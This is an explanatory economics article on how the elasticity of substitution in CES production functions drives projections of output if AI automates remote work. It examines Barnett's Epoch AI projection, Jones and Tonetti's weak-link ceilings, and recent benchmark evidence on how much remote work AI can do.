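# The elasticity of substitution in projections of what automating remote work would do to output

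## Production functions and the elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Economists have mostly applied it to capital and labour, but some forecasts about AI also use it. These forecasts divide all work into work that someone can do entirely through a computer and everything else, then estimate how total output would change if AI made the computer-based work a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful. The estimated increases range from a few per cent to several hundredfold, mostly because of differences in the elasticity used.

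The forecasts start from a production function, a formula that takes quantities of inputs and returns the most output that a given technology can produce from them. A bakery's function would take flour, ovens and bakers' hours and return loaves. Economists devised the idea for single firms, and macroeconomists later applied it to whole countries, relating national output to a few very broad inputs. *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions* (Miller 2008) describes how the US Congressional Budget Office uses one to project potential output and the split of national income between capital and labour, which matters for the budget because the two kinds of income are taxed differently. A forecaster can also raise one input and calculate the new output, even for a quantity of that input that no economy has ever had.

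Robert Solow, one of the founders of the method, wrote in 1957 that talking seriously about an economy-wide production function took more than the usual "willing suspension of disbelief". The problem is that programmers, accountants and translators can strictly be combined into a single quantity of remote work only if the rate at which a firm can trade a programmer for an accountant does not depend on how many nurses and electricians there are. Miller judges that real economies do not meet conditions of this kind, and concludes that the good fit of these functions to past data is probably a statistical artefact. Miller still recommends using one for budget forecasts, where a formula can predict well without being a true description. That defence is weaker for forecasts of automated remote work, which apply the elasticity far outside any data and therefore depend on it describing something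 real.

### The CES function

Most of these forecasts use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, writes it for remote work as

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output. R is the remote input, the quantity of work that people or AI can do wholly through a computer, and N is the non-remote input, the quantity of all other work. A is a scale factor for the general level of technology. The share parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight on remote work. The substitution parameter ρ can take any value up to 1 and determines how well the two inputs substitute for each other. Doubling both R and N doubles Y.

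Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the function to economics in a 1961 paper on capital and labour. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) treats it as a case of multiple simultaneous discovery. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) lists earlier versions from 1954 and 1960.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio R/N that firms use when the relative price of the two inputs changes by one per cent and output stays fixed. To get it from the formula, begin with each input's marginal product, the extra output from a little more of that input. Differentiating Y with respect to R gives

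∂Y/∂R = αA[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ − 1) · R^(ρ − 1)

The expression for N is the same with (1 − α) in place of the first α and N^(ρ − 1) at the end. In the ratio of the two, A and the long bracket cancel:

(∂Y/∂R) / (∂Y/∂N) = (α/(1 − α)) · (R/N)^(ρ − 1)

In a competitive market this ratio is also the ratio of prices, p_R/p_N. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the usual reason: if a firm pays an input less than its marginal product, a rival will offer more, and if the input costs more than it adds, the firm will stop using it. Putting p_R/p_N on the left, taking logarithms and solving for the quantities gives

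ln(R/N) = constant − (1/(1 − ρ)) · ln(p_R/p_N)

So a one per cent fall in the relative price of remote work raises R/N by 1/(1 − ρ) per cent, which gives σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or equivalently ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Since σ does not depend on R or N, using the formula means assuming that the elasticity is the same whether remote work is scarce or a thousand times more abundant than today.

### Special cases

To see how σ affects output, suppose A is 1, α is one half and both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Remote work then rises to 4 while non-remote work stays at 1.

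When σ = 0, the inputs combine only in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to the smaller of R and N. Trammell and Korinek give the example of left and right shoes. Adding three left shoes to one pair makes no more pairs, so output stays at 1.

When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. But as ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches Y = A·R^α·N^(1 − α). This is the Cobb–Douglas function, named after the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas, who fitted it to US manufacturing in 1928. With this function, output rises to the square root of 4, which is 2.

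When σ is infinite, ρ is 1 and the inputs are perfect substitutes. Output is then a weighted sum, αR + (1 − α)N, which is 2.5 here. If the inputs' prices differed after adjusting for their weights, a firm would buy only the cheaper one.

The table adds two values in between. In every row, remote and non-remote work start at the same price, and each accounts for half of all spending.

| σ | ρ | Output after R quadruples | Price of remote work relative to non-remote work | Remote work's share of costs |
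|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.6 | 1/16 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/4 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1/2 | 67% |
| ∞ | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 80% |

Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. An economy can produce something from remote work alone if σ is above 1, but if σ is 1 or less, it produces nothing without non-remote work, however much remote work it has.

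### The cost-share rule

The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. Multiplying the price ratio by the quantity ratio gives spending on remote work relative to spending on non-remote work:

(p_R·R) / (p_N·N) = (α/(1 − α)) · (R/N)^ρ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a rise in R/N lowers the right-hand side and remote work's share of costs falls. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the share rises. In the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ equals 1, the quantities drop out and the share stays constant.

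The elasticity of substitution, σ, also determines how much the relative price of remote work changes. For firms to use one per cent more remote work relative to non-remote work, its relative price has to fall by 1/σ per cent. If σ is 0.5, the price has to fall by two per cent, so relative spending on remote work drops by about one per cent. If σ is 2, the price has to fall by only half a per cent, so relative spending rises.

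Cost shares matter for growth because, when price equals marginal product, an input's share is the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by one per cent. If remote work's share is 50 per cent, one per cent more remote work raises output by about half a per cent; if its share is 20 per cent, output rises by about a fifth of a per cent. As a complement becomes more abundant, its share shrinks and each further one per cent adds less to output, whereas a substitute's share grows and each further one per cent adds more.

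When R and N are both 1, the right-hand side of the rule is α/(1 − α), so α is remote work's share of costs. This works only because the two inputs start at the same number. Embrey shows what goes wrong otherwise, using the example of a goldsmith who needs 100 grams of gold for every month of skilled labour. Gold costs $40 a gram and labour costs $4,000 a month, so gold accounts for half of the spending. For a CES function with σ = 0.5 to reproduce those choices, the "share" parameter on gold has to be 100/101 if the goldsmith weighs the gold in grams, and 1/10,001 if in tonnes. The parameter stays at one half regardless of the unit only in the Cobb–Douglas case.

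The solution is to divide each input by its starting quantity, so that both begin at 1 and R = 100 means a hundred times as much remote work as at the start. Then α is the initial cost share and A is the initial output, whatever the value of σ. Forecasts at different elasticities can be compared fairly because they start from the same economy and differ only in how it responds. With unscaled inputs, changing σ while holding α fixed would also change the starting economy.

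### Farming and textiles

Epoch AI illustrates the two directions with episodes from economic history. Farming was most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies, and its share shrank as machines took over the work. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service says that farming's share of American GDP and employment fell progressively over the twentieth century. By 2023, according to its *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*, farms produced about 0.8 per cent of GDP. Trammell and Korinek explain the pattern by low substitutability. When food was much scarcer, its owners could charge so much that people spent a larger part of their incomes on it.

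The textile industry, by contrast, became a larger part of the British economy during the Industrial Revolution as its technology improved quickly. *Cotton* (Allen 2009) reports that England spun about 3 million pounds of cotton yarn a year in the middle of the eighteenth century, and that by the 1830s the industry employed 425,000 people and made up 8 per cent of British GDP. *Too Much Revolution* (Clark 2000) estimates that productivity in spinning and weaving grew 2.5 per cent a year between 1760 and 1860, while about two thirds of the economy had almost no productivity growth.

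These examples illustrate the idea, but neither isolates σ. Food's share of spending falls partly because people get richer. Clark reports that among poor British families of the period, a one per cent rise in income went with a rise of only about 0.6 per cent in spending on food. Food's share of their budgets would therefore have shrunk as incomes grew, even if its relative price had not changed. The CES function has no term for this effect of income, so someone fitting it to such data could mistake the effect for a low elasticity.

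British farming is a worse example than American farming. Its share of national product also fell, from 37 per cent in 1760 to 18 per cent in 1861 on the estimates that Clark reviews, but Clark argues that farm productivity grew by only about 0.2 per cent a year over that century, too slowly for abundance to have driven the share down. The population grew, the land could not employ many more people, and Britain imported food and raw materials and paid for them with manufactured exports.

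Those exports complicate the textile case as well. In the mid-eighteenth century Bengal was spinning about 85 million pounds of cotton a year, by Allen's figures, and competing with European producers in markets such as Africa. British cloth output could grow so fast partly because one country's cloth is a close substitute for another's, so British cloth could displace cloth from elsewhere. An economy-wide elasticity has to capture something closer to how easily cloth replaces food or housing. If AI made remote work abundant everywhere at once, there would be no foreign producers of expensive remote work to displace. Trammell and Korinek's example of factory-made and handmade goods has less of this problem. As factories made their products plentiful, people spent more of their incomes on them.

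### Firms and consumers

Some of these examples concern consumers rather than producers. The same CES function describes consumer demand if R and N are quantities of two goods and Y is the satisfaction a household gets from them. In that case, σ measures how much households shift their purchases when relative prices change. Embrey even calls any production function a specialised version of some decision-maker's utility function.

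A production function for a whole economy combines the two kinds of substitution. Suppose that making software took only remote work and cutting hair took only non-remote work. No firm could replace one kind of work with the other. But if remote work became cheaper, so would software, households would buy more of it relative to haircuts, and the economy would use more remote work per unit of non-remote work. The economy's σ would then be the consumers' elasticity of substitution between software and haircuts. When a clinic replaces an in-person examination with a video call, the substitution happens inside production, and how easy it is depends more on medicine and technology than on tastes. There is no reason for the two elasticities to be equal, so an estimate of one may be a poor guide to the other.

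## How a projection of remote-work automation is built

The best-known projection of this kind is Matthew Barnett's, which Epoch AI published in its newsletter in 2025. Progress in robotics was slower than in language and vision, so Barnett asked what would happen to the American economy if AI automated only remote work.

Barnett sets the share parameter α to 0.34, multiplies the remote input R by somewhere between 100 and 1,000, raises the non-remote input N to allow for people who change jobs, and calculates output Y for two values of σ. Output roughly doubles when σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold when σ is 10. The difference between these results comes from σ, but the other inputs are also guesses of varying quality, and some of them change the result considerably when σ is 0.5.

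### Counting remote tasks

The figure of 0.34 comes from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks each occupation down into tasks. Barnett used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to classify each task by whether someone could do it remotely, based on its description. The model classified 34 per cent of the tasks as remote. Barnett then checked a small random sample and thought the labels seemed accurate, but this check does not give an error rate.

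Barnett chose tasks over whole occupations because automation rarely removes an occupation all at once. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, a widely cited 2020 study, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had instead sorted nearly 1,000 occupations using survey answers about working conditions, such as whether most workers were outdoors every day or whether the average worker used email less than once a month. They concluded that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for about 46 per cent of wages. When they extended the method to other countries, the results correlated well with how many people there reported working from home during the pandemic.

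The 34 and 37 per cent figures are close, but the two methods give very different results for jobs. Only 13 per cent of occupations have all five of their most important tasks in GPT-4o's remote group, or 18 per cent if only the top three tasks count. According to Barnett, this is because Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do from home in an emergency, when standards slipped and a doctor might see patients by video, whereas the task labels were meant to identify work that an AI agent controlling a computer might soon do. That explanation seems plausible, but Barnett's count is also stricter, because one in-person task among the top five excludes an occupation.

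Remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. If they were scattered at random, the chance that five tasks from the same occupation were all remote would be 0.34 to the fifth power, or about half a per cent, but 13 per cent of occupations look fully remote. Most remote work still seems to be in mixed jobs. If occupations have similar numbers of tasks, those that look fully remote can contain at most 13 of the 34 percentage points of remote tasks. The rest is work like a nurse's record-keeping or a builder's invoices.

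### Tasks and wages

In the CES formula, α is remote work's initial share of costs, which a count of tasks only roughly approximates. Setting α to 34 per cent, remote work's share of tasks, treats a lawyer's drafting and a clerk's data entry as equally valuable.

Judging by Dingel and Neiman's figures, counting tasks equally probably makes the projection a little too low. If 37 per cent of jobs earn 46 per cent of wages, those jobs pay on average about 45 per cent more than the others. If remote tasks carry the same premium, 34 per cent of tasks would account for about 43 per cent of wages. Using 0.43 instead of 0.34 in the formula, with σ at 0.5 and everything else as Barnett has it, raises the final result from about 1.9 times today's output to about 2.2 times.

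### Remote work and work that AI can do

Barnett assumes that AI automates the tasks GPT-4o labelled as remote, but the label only records whether a person could do the task through a computer. Some remote tasks would still be hard to hand over to AI. A tutor can teach by video, but some families will want a human tutor, and a company may need an accountant who can take legal responsibility for the accounts. If people keep doing such work, the automated part of the economy is smaller than 34 per cent.

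Barnett leaves out robotics, through which AI might also take over non-remote work, and notes that progress there would push growth higher. That omission was easier to defend in early 2025 than it is now. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in November 2026, on a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-arm robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 did better than the other frontier models tested on the same set-up, and better than most systems built specifically to control robots. Controlling simulated arms is still far from being able to rewire a house. But when σ = 0.5, the scarcity of non-remote work holds output down, so even modest automation of that work would raise output more than another tenfold rise in R.

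### A hundred to a thousand times as much remote work

Once AI can do any remote task as well as a person, each running copy amounts to another remote worker. Barnett therefore represents automation as a large increase in R, and uses some arithmetic to check whether the increase is physically possible.

If a digital worker needs 10^14 floating-point operations per second, ten billion of them running continuously would need 10^24. Barnett equates this to roughly 250 million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips working at maximum efficiency, or 40 workers per chip. He thought projections of chip capacity made this total achievable in the early 2030s.

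Ten billion digital workers would be enough for the range Barnett uses. The United States employs roughly 160 million people, so 34 per cent of its work equals about 54 million full-time remote workers, and ten billion is about 185 times that. Software can run all week, about four times as long as a 40-hour working week, so the multiple in hours is nearly 800. This assumes that all ten billion work for the American economy. It is also sensitive to the figure of 10^14 for the computation each digital worker needs, which Barnett offers only as an illustration. If each needed ten times as much, the same chips would support one billion workers, or about 80 times today's remote hours.

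The formula treats the increase in R as free, leaving out the cost of chips and electricity. In practice, AI labour costs money, sometimes a lot. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to add to a real software project. At its maximum effort setting, the average was $44.70, and the score was lower than at the next setting down. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) remarks that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

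How much the missing cost matters depends on σ. If σ = 0.5 and R rises a hundredfold, the marginal product of remote work falls by a factor of about 2,800, so an hour of work worth $40 today would be worth about one and a half cents. Unless AI workers were almost free, firms would stop adding them well before that point. Stopping early would lower projected output only slightly, because a tenfold rise in R already brings output to 1.8 times its starting level, and the rest of the hundredfold rise only takes it to 1.9.

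With σ = 10, the same hour of remote work would still be worth about $36. Firms would want as many AI workers as anyone could supply, so supply would be the constraint. Much of the work of building data centres and power stations is non-remote, but the formula treats all non-remote work as free for other uses. Assuming costless supply is therefore much more generous in the optimistic case than in the pessimistic one.

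### People who change jobs

Barnett assumes that about half of the people whom AI displaces from remote work move into non-remote work. If 34 per cent of work is remote at the start, then 17 percentage points move to non-remote work, which raises N from 66 to 83, an increase of 26 per cent.

When σ is 0.5, a large part of the projected gain in output depends on displaced workers moving to other work. If none move, output levels off at about 1.5 times its starting value, however many AI workers there are. If half move, it levels off at 1.9 times, and if all move, at 2.3 times. More than two fifths of the gain in Barnett's pessimistic case therefore comes from people taking up other work. In the optimistic case, this reallocation hardly matters because AI does nearly everything.

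Barnett gives no evidence for the figure of one half. The task labels suggest that it may be too low, since so much remote work is in mixed jobs. A nurse who no longer has to write up notes can spend the time with patients without changing occupation or retraining. A full-time programmer, by contrast, would need years to become an electrician, yet the formula counts the new electrician as fully productive from the first day. Which consideration matters more is unclear and probably depends on how long the transition takes, which the formula cannot represent because it does not include time.

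### The doubling and the tenfold increase

Barnett takes his lower value, σ = 0.5, from studies of how people substitute between food and other goods, and calls it pessimistic. His higher value, σ = 10, which he considers more likely, is roughly what he infers from the economy's performance during the pandemic. He thinks GDP would very probably more than double if AI fully automated remote work, that a tenfold expansion seems probable, and that a hundredfold one "does not seem out of the question". Describing the higher case as "more than tenfold" is cautious, since the formula gives about thirtyfold even at the bottom of his range for R.

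The model behind the first charts started from the wrong values. Barnett corrected the charts quickly after a reader pointed out the error. This mistake is easy to make with a CES function if the inputs are not scaled to start at 1.

Barnett converts the totals into growth rates by assuming that the whole change takes ten years. Doubling output over a decade requires growth of 7.2 per cent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 25.9 per cent, which he describes as far beyond anything in American history. The ten years are a separate assumption, because the model only compares an economy before and after automation. Over twenty years the rates would be 3.5 and 12.2 per cent. With the pessimistic inputs, output rises to 1.9 times its original level, not quite double, so the rate over a decade is 6.6 per cent, slightly below the 7 per cent that Barnett mentions.

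The formula also has constant returns to scale, so doubling both R and N doubles output. Barnett thinks this makes even his optimistic case conservative. He argues that larger populations have historically produced more technological progress, so doubling all the inputs has eventually more than doubled output. Billions of digital workers could have the same effect by speeding up research, including research on AI. That would raise the scale factor A, which Barnett holds fixed. Doubling A would double output again, whatever the value of σ.

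This argument seems right about ideas, but another simplification pushes the projection up. The formula's only inputs are two kinds of work, so its assumption of constant returns requires land, buildings and machines to expand in step with the workforce. A retrained electrician needs a van and tools, and a hospital with the same number of beds cannot treat a quarter more patients just because more people want to work there. Research might eventually ease those limits too. Whether the projection is conservative overall depends on which of the two effects is larger and how soon it arrives, and the model gives no way to tell.

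### How much remote work AI can do now

Barnett assumes that AI can do all remote work. The closest thing to a direct measure of this is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, product animations, data analysis and video editing. The original work took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, with a median cost of $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and produces finished work. Three human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

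In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. These were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. Many of the failures were basic, such as handing in corrupt files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The best score has risen very fast since then. It was 15.8 per cent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the early improvement came from better testing conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software, whereas by July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise drafts. But scores under the July conditions still ranged from 6.3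 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 15.8 per cent for Fable 5, so better models probably account for most of the rise.

The July tests also give a rough idea of what such labour costs. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, each acceptable result would cost up to $950, more than the average professional charged, and someone would still have to pick out the acceptable ones. A model that succeeded 41.3 per cent of the time on the same budget would lower that maximum to about $360. These are upper limits because many projects finished below the cap, but they are still far above the near-zero cost that would make a hundredfold rise in R worthwhile if σ were 0.5.

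A high score would still not establish Barnett's premise. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, work done in a team, such as project management, and work that evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end software development. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that each task is a single request with all the necessary information attached. An office worker has to find out what the client wants, search through mostly irrelevant files, and keep the company's policies in mind. Brand and Burnham expect that even if scores were very high, people would delegate more of their work to AI and spend more time planning and checking it, much as programmers now do.

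Tests on ordinary office work have given similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

Whether AI can do all remote work or only most of it matters a great deal for the formula. Suppose AI could do nine tenths of every remote project and people had to do the rest. If all of today's remote workers concentrated on that last tenth, they could complete ten times as many projects, so R would rise tenfold and no further. No remote workers would be free to move into non-remote work, and if half moved anyway, R would rise only fivefold.

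## How the projected output changes with the elasticity

The table below gives output after remote work rises tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, for eight values of σ. Remote work initially accounts for 34 per cent of costs, and output starts at 1. Non-remote work stays at its starting level, so nobody changes jobs. The last column gives the output ceiling, the finite level that output approaches as remote work grows without limit if σ is below 1.

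| σ | R × 10 | R × 100 | R × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10.5 | none |
| 2 | 3.0 | 16 | 130 | none |
| 4 | 3.5 | 26 | 241 | none |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31 | 303 | none |
| ∞ | 4.1 | 35 | 341 | none |

Two of the rows are easy to check by hand. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the CES function becomes

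Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

N stays at 1, so the second term is always 0.66. At the start R is also 1, so the terms add up to 1 and output is 1. When R is 100, the first term shrinks to 0.0034, the sum is 0.6634 and output is 1.507. When R is 1,000, the first term is 0.00034, the sum is 0.66034 and output is 1.514. Increasing remote work from 100 to 1,000 times today's amount therefore adds less than one per cent of today's output.

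When σ is 2, ρ is one half and the function becomes

Y = (0.34√R + 0.66√N)²

With R at 100, the bracket is 3.4 + 0.66 = 4.06, and output is its square, 16.5. With R at 1,000, the square root of R is about 31.6, so the bracket is 10.75 + 0.66 = 11.41 and output is 130. Non-remote work contributes 0.66 to the bracket in both cases, but the remote-work term grows without limit as R increases.

The rows differ much less in the tenfold column, which covers the case where AI can do only nine tenths of each remote project. At σ = 0.5, this restriction would lower output only slightly, from 1.51 to 1.44, but at σ = 10 it would lower output from 303 to 3.8. Even if people had to do only one per cent of each project, R could rise at most a hundredfold, and output at σ = 10 could reach no more than 31. Only the optimistic projection therefore depends on AI doing practically all of remote work.

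### Small and large increases

The elasticity hardly matters for small changes in the amount of remote work. Ten per cent more remote work raises output by 3.1 per cent at σ = 0.3 and by 3.4 per cent at σ = 10. Both figures are close to 10 per cent times remote work's share of costs. This rule, known as Hulten's theorem, works because the share barely changes when the increase is small.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, study what this rule misses when shocks are large. Allowing for the changing shares and other nonlinear effects almost triples their estimate of the effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Those shocks made oil scarce, whereas automation would make remote work abundant. When inputs are complements, losing much of one lowers output far more than gaining much of it raises output. At σ = 0.5, losing nine tenths of all remote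 work would cut output by three quarters, but having ten times as much would raise it by only 44 per cent.

Year-to-year changes in the amount of remote work are usually small. They would leave output almost the same in every row of the table, so output figures alone are a poor guide to which row is right.

### The output ceiling

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the remote term in the CES function, αR^ρ, shrinks towards zero as R grows. With A at 1, that leaves

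Y → (1 − α)^(1/ρ) · N

Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the exponent 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ). Write s for the initial cost share of the automated work, which is the same as α when the inputs start at 1. With N also at 1, the ceiling is

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

For remote work, 1/(1 − s) is 1/0.66, or 1.515. The exponent rises from 0 at σ = 0 to 0.43 at σ = 0.3, 1 at σ = 0.5, 3 at σ = 0.75 and 9 at σ = 0.9. The ceiling is 1.515 raised to this exponent, so it is 1 at σ = 0, 1.52 at σ = 0.5 and 42 at σ = 0.9.

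Output can rise even though the amount of non-remote work stays the same, because each hour of that work produces more. A builder with unlimited free design and scheduling would waste less material and keep the bricklayers waiting less often. But somebody still has to lay the bricks, and once the plans are as good as they can usefully be, more design work adds nothing.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the same formula for an economy with any number of tasks. They divide the tasks into a group that machines come to do with infinite productivity and a group that does not change. The first group's term goes to zero, as the remote term did above. They then use the groups' cost shares to eliminate the weights on individual tasks, leaving only s and σ. This helps because economists can measure cost shares, whereas earlier versions relied on the fraction of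 tasks that machines take over, which is hard to observe. Jones and Tonetti call a task a weak link if it limits total output however abundant the others become, and when σ is below 1 every task is potentially one.

### Unlimited software and unlimited cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti first apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. If AI supplied unlimited quantities of everything that software now does, GDP would rise by 0.7 per cent at σ = 0.25, by 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 6 per cent at σ = 0.75.

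When s is small, the ceiling is approximately 1 + σs/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5 this is 1 + s, so the percentage gain equals the cost share. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at a Stanford reunion, Jones (2026) presents this as a general rule and concludes that infinite software would make people "just 2% richer". The rule holds only when s is small and σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's baseline, infinite software would add only 0.9 per cent.

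Their second calculation is closer to the automation of remote work. They define cognitive work as anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this goes to cognitive work, so s is one third. They report that unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 18 per cent at σ = 0.3, although the formula's result rounds to 19 per cent. GDP would be 1.5 times its starting level at σ = 0.5 and about 3.4 times at σ = 0.75.

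The 19 per cent figure also appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), in which the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay summarizes it. The summary describes the calculation as AI substituting for 50 per cent of economic inputs. The formula would give 35 per cent for half of all inputs, so the 19 per cent must refer to half of labour's share, as in Jones and Tonetti's version. The summary's forecast of modest growth effects rests partly on calculations like this one. But the same unlimited cognitive work more than triples GDP at σ = 0.75, so the calculation supports a modest forecast only for readers who already accept a low elasticity.

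Jones and Tonetti's one third and the 34 per cent in Epoch AI's projection are shares of different things. The projection's formula contains only work, so its 34 per cent is a share of work. If capital receives a third of GDP, 34 per cent of work is only about 23 per cent of GDP, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 falls from 1.52 to 1.29. Which ceiling is better depends on whether buildings and machines expand along with the workforce. Jones and Tonetti's calculation keeps them fixed, while the projection in effect lets them expand. The lower ceiling is probably closer to the truth in the first years after automation, and the higher one after investment has had time to catch up.

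The ceiling rises faster as s approaches 1. If progress in robotics raised the automated share from 34 to 50 per cent, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 1.52 to 2, a bigger gain than any further increase in remote work could bring. Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which machines never do the last 5 per cent of tasks. Their examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Unlimited amounts of the other 95 per cent of tasks would multiply output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3 and 20 at σ = 0.5.

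In the talk, Jones says that making 17 out of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If each link accounts for the same share of costs, output in the formula rises by a factor of 2.3 at σ = 0.3 and 6.7 at σ = 0.5. These gains are modest compared with an infinite increase, but more than doubling an economy's output would be a very large change by ordinary standards.

### How reallocation raises the ceiling

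The calculations so far assume that no one moves between remote and non-remote work. The ceiling on output is (1 − α)^(1/ρ) multiplied by N, so it rises in proportion to non-remote work. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a critique of the projection from March 2025, attributes this to constant returns to scale, because non-remote work is the only input left to double when remote work is unlimited.

If a fraction m of displaced remote workers moves into non-remote work, N rises from 1 to 1 + m·α/(1 − α), which is 1 + 0.515m when α is 0.34. N is 1.26 if half of them move and 1.52 if all of them do. These values give the following ceilings.

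| σ | Nobody moves | Half move | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.91 | 2.30 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

Moving half of the displaced workers to other work raises every ceiling on output by 26 per cent, but this is a larger share of the total gain when σ is low. At σ = 0.3, output rises by at most 19 per cent if nobody moves and 50 per cent if half do, so reallocation accounts for about three fifths of the gain. At σ = 0.75, it accounts for about a quarter. At σ = 0, additional remote work does not raise output by itself, so the entire gain comes from displaced workers doing other work.

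The "doubling" in the pessimistic case therefore requires about 62 per cent of displaced workers to move. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* gives a range of 1.5 to 3 at σ = 0.5, depending on how many people move, but with α at 0.34 the formula gives at most 2.3, even if everyone does. Reaching 3 requires an α of about 0.42, which is close to the 0.43 that comes from weighting remote tasks by pay.

Jones and Tonetti's figures assume that displaced workers do not move to other tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the projection's 1.9. If half of the displaced cognitive workers took up the remaining human tasks at full productivity, and the stock of machines stayed the same, the gain in GDP at σ = 0.3 would be about 39 per cent instead of the headline 19, which is still far from a doubling.

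At σ = 10, by contrast, moving half of the displaced workers raises output by less than one per cent if R has risen a hundredfold, and by about 0.1 per cent if it has risen a thousandfold.

### Elasticities close to 1

As σ rises toward 1, the ceiling's exponent, σ/(1 − σ), grows without limit, and the ceiling grows with it. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling. Output is then proportional to R^0.34, so every tenfold increase in remote work multiplies output by 2.2, however much remote work there already is. More generally, making one input abundant can raise output indefinitely only if σ is at least 1.

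If σ is 1 or above, making even a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti treat this result, which seems absurd, as a reason to think that σ is below 1. But the absurdity comes at least as much from assuming infinite productivity as from the elasticity. At σ = 1, a thousandfold increase in software, which has a 2 per cent share, would raise GDP by 15 per cent and a millionfold increase by 32 per cent, gains that may be too large but are not absurd.

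Jones has a better argument from the history of computing. People now carry around 100 million times as many transistors as they could have in the early 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. As an illustration, if computing began with 4 per cent of costs and transistors are a fair measure of its quantity, the increase would have raised output by 4 per cent at σ = 0.5, roughly doubled it at σ = 1, and multiplied it by about 160,000 at σ = 2. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of 2 between computing and everything else. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between 0.5 and 1, because output has grown for many other reasons since the 1970s.

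For any finite increase in remote work, projected output changes smoothly as σ passes through 1. A thousandfold increase raises output to 6.1 times today's level at σ = 0.9, 9.9 times at σ = 0.99, 10.5 times at σ = 1 and 17.5 times at σ = 1.1. Output still has a ceiling at σ = 0.99, but the ceiling is about 7 × 10^17 times today's output, so it has no practical importance. An economist who knew only that σ was slightly below 1 would therefore know very little about the effect of a thousandfold increase.

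How far σ is from 1, and in which direction, matters more. Between 0.75 and 2, the result of a thousandfold increase rises from 3 to 130, so a modest error in the elasticity can change the forecast drastically. Between 4 and infinity, it rises only from 241 to 341, so someone who is confident that σ is at least 4 has little reason to argue about whether it is 5 or 10.

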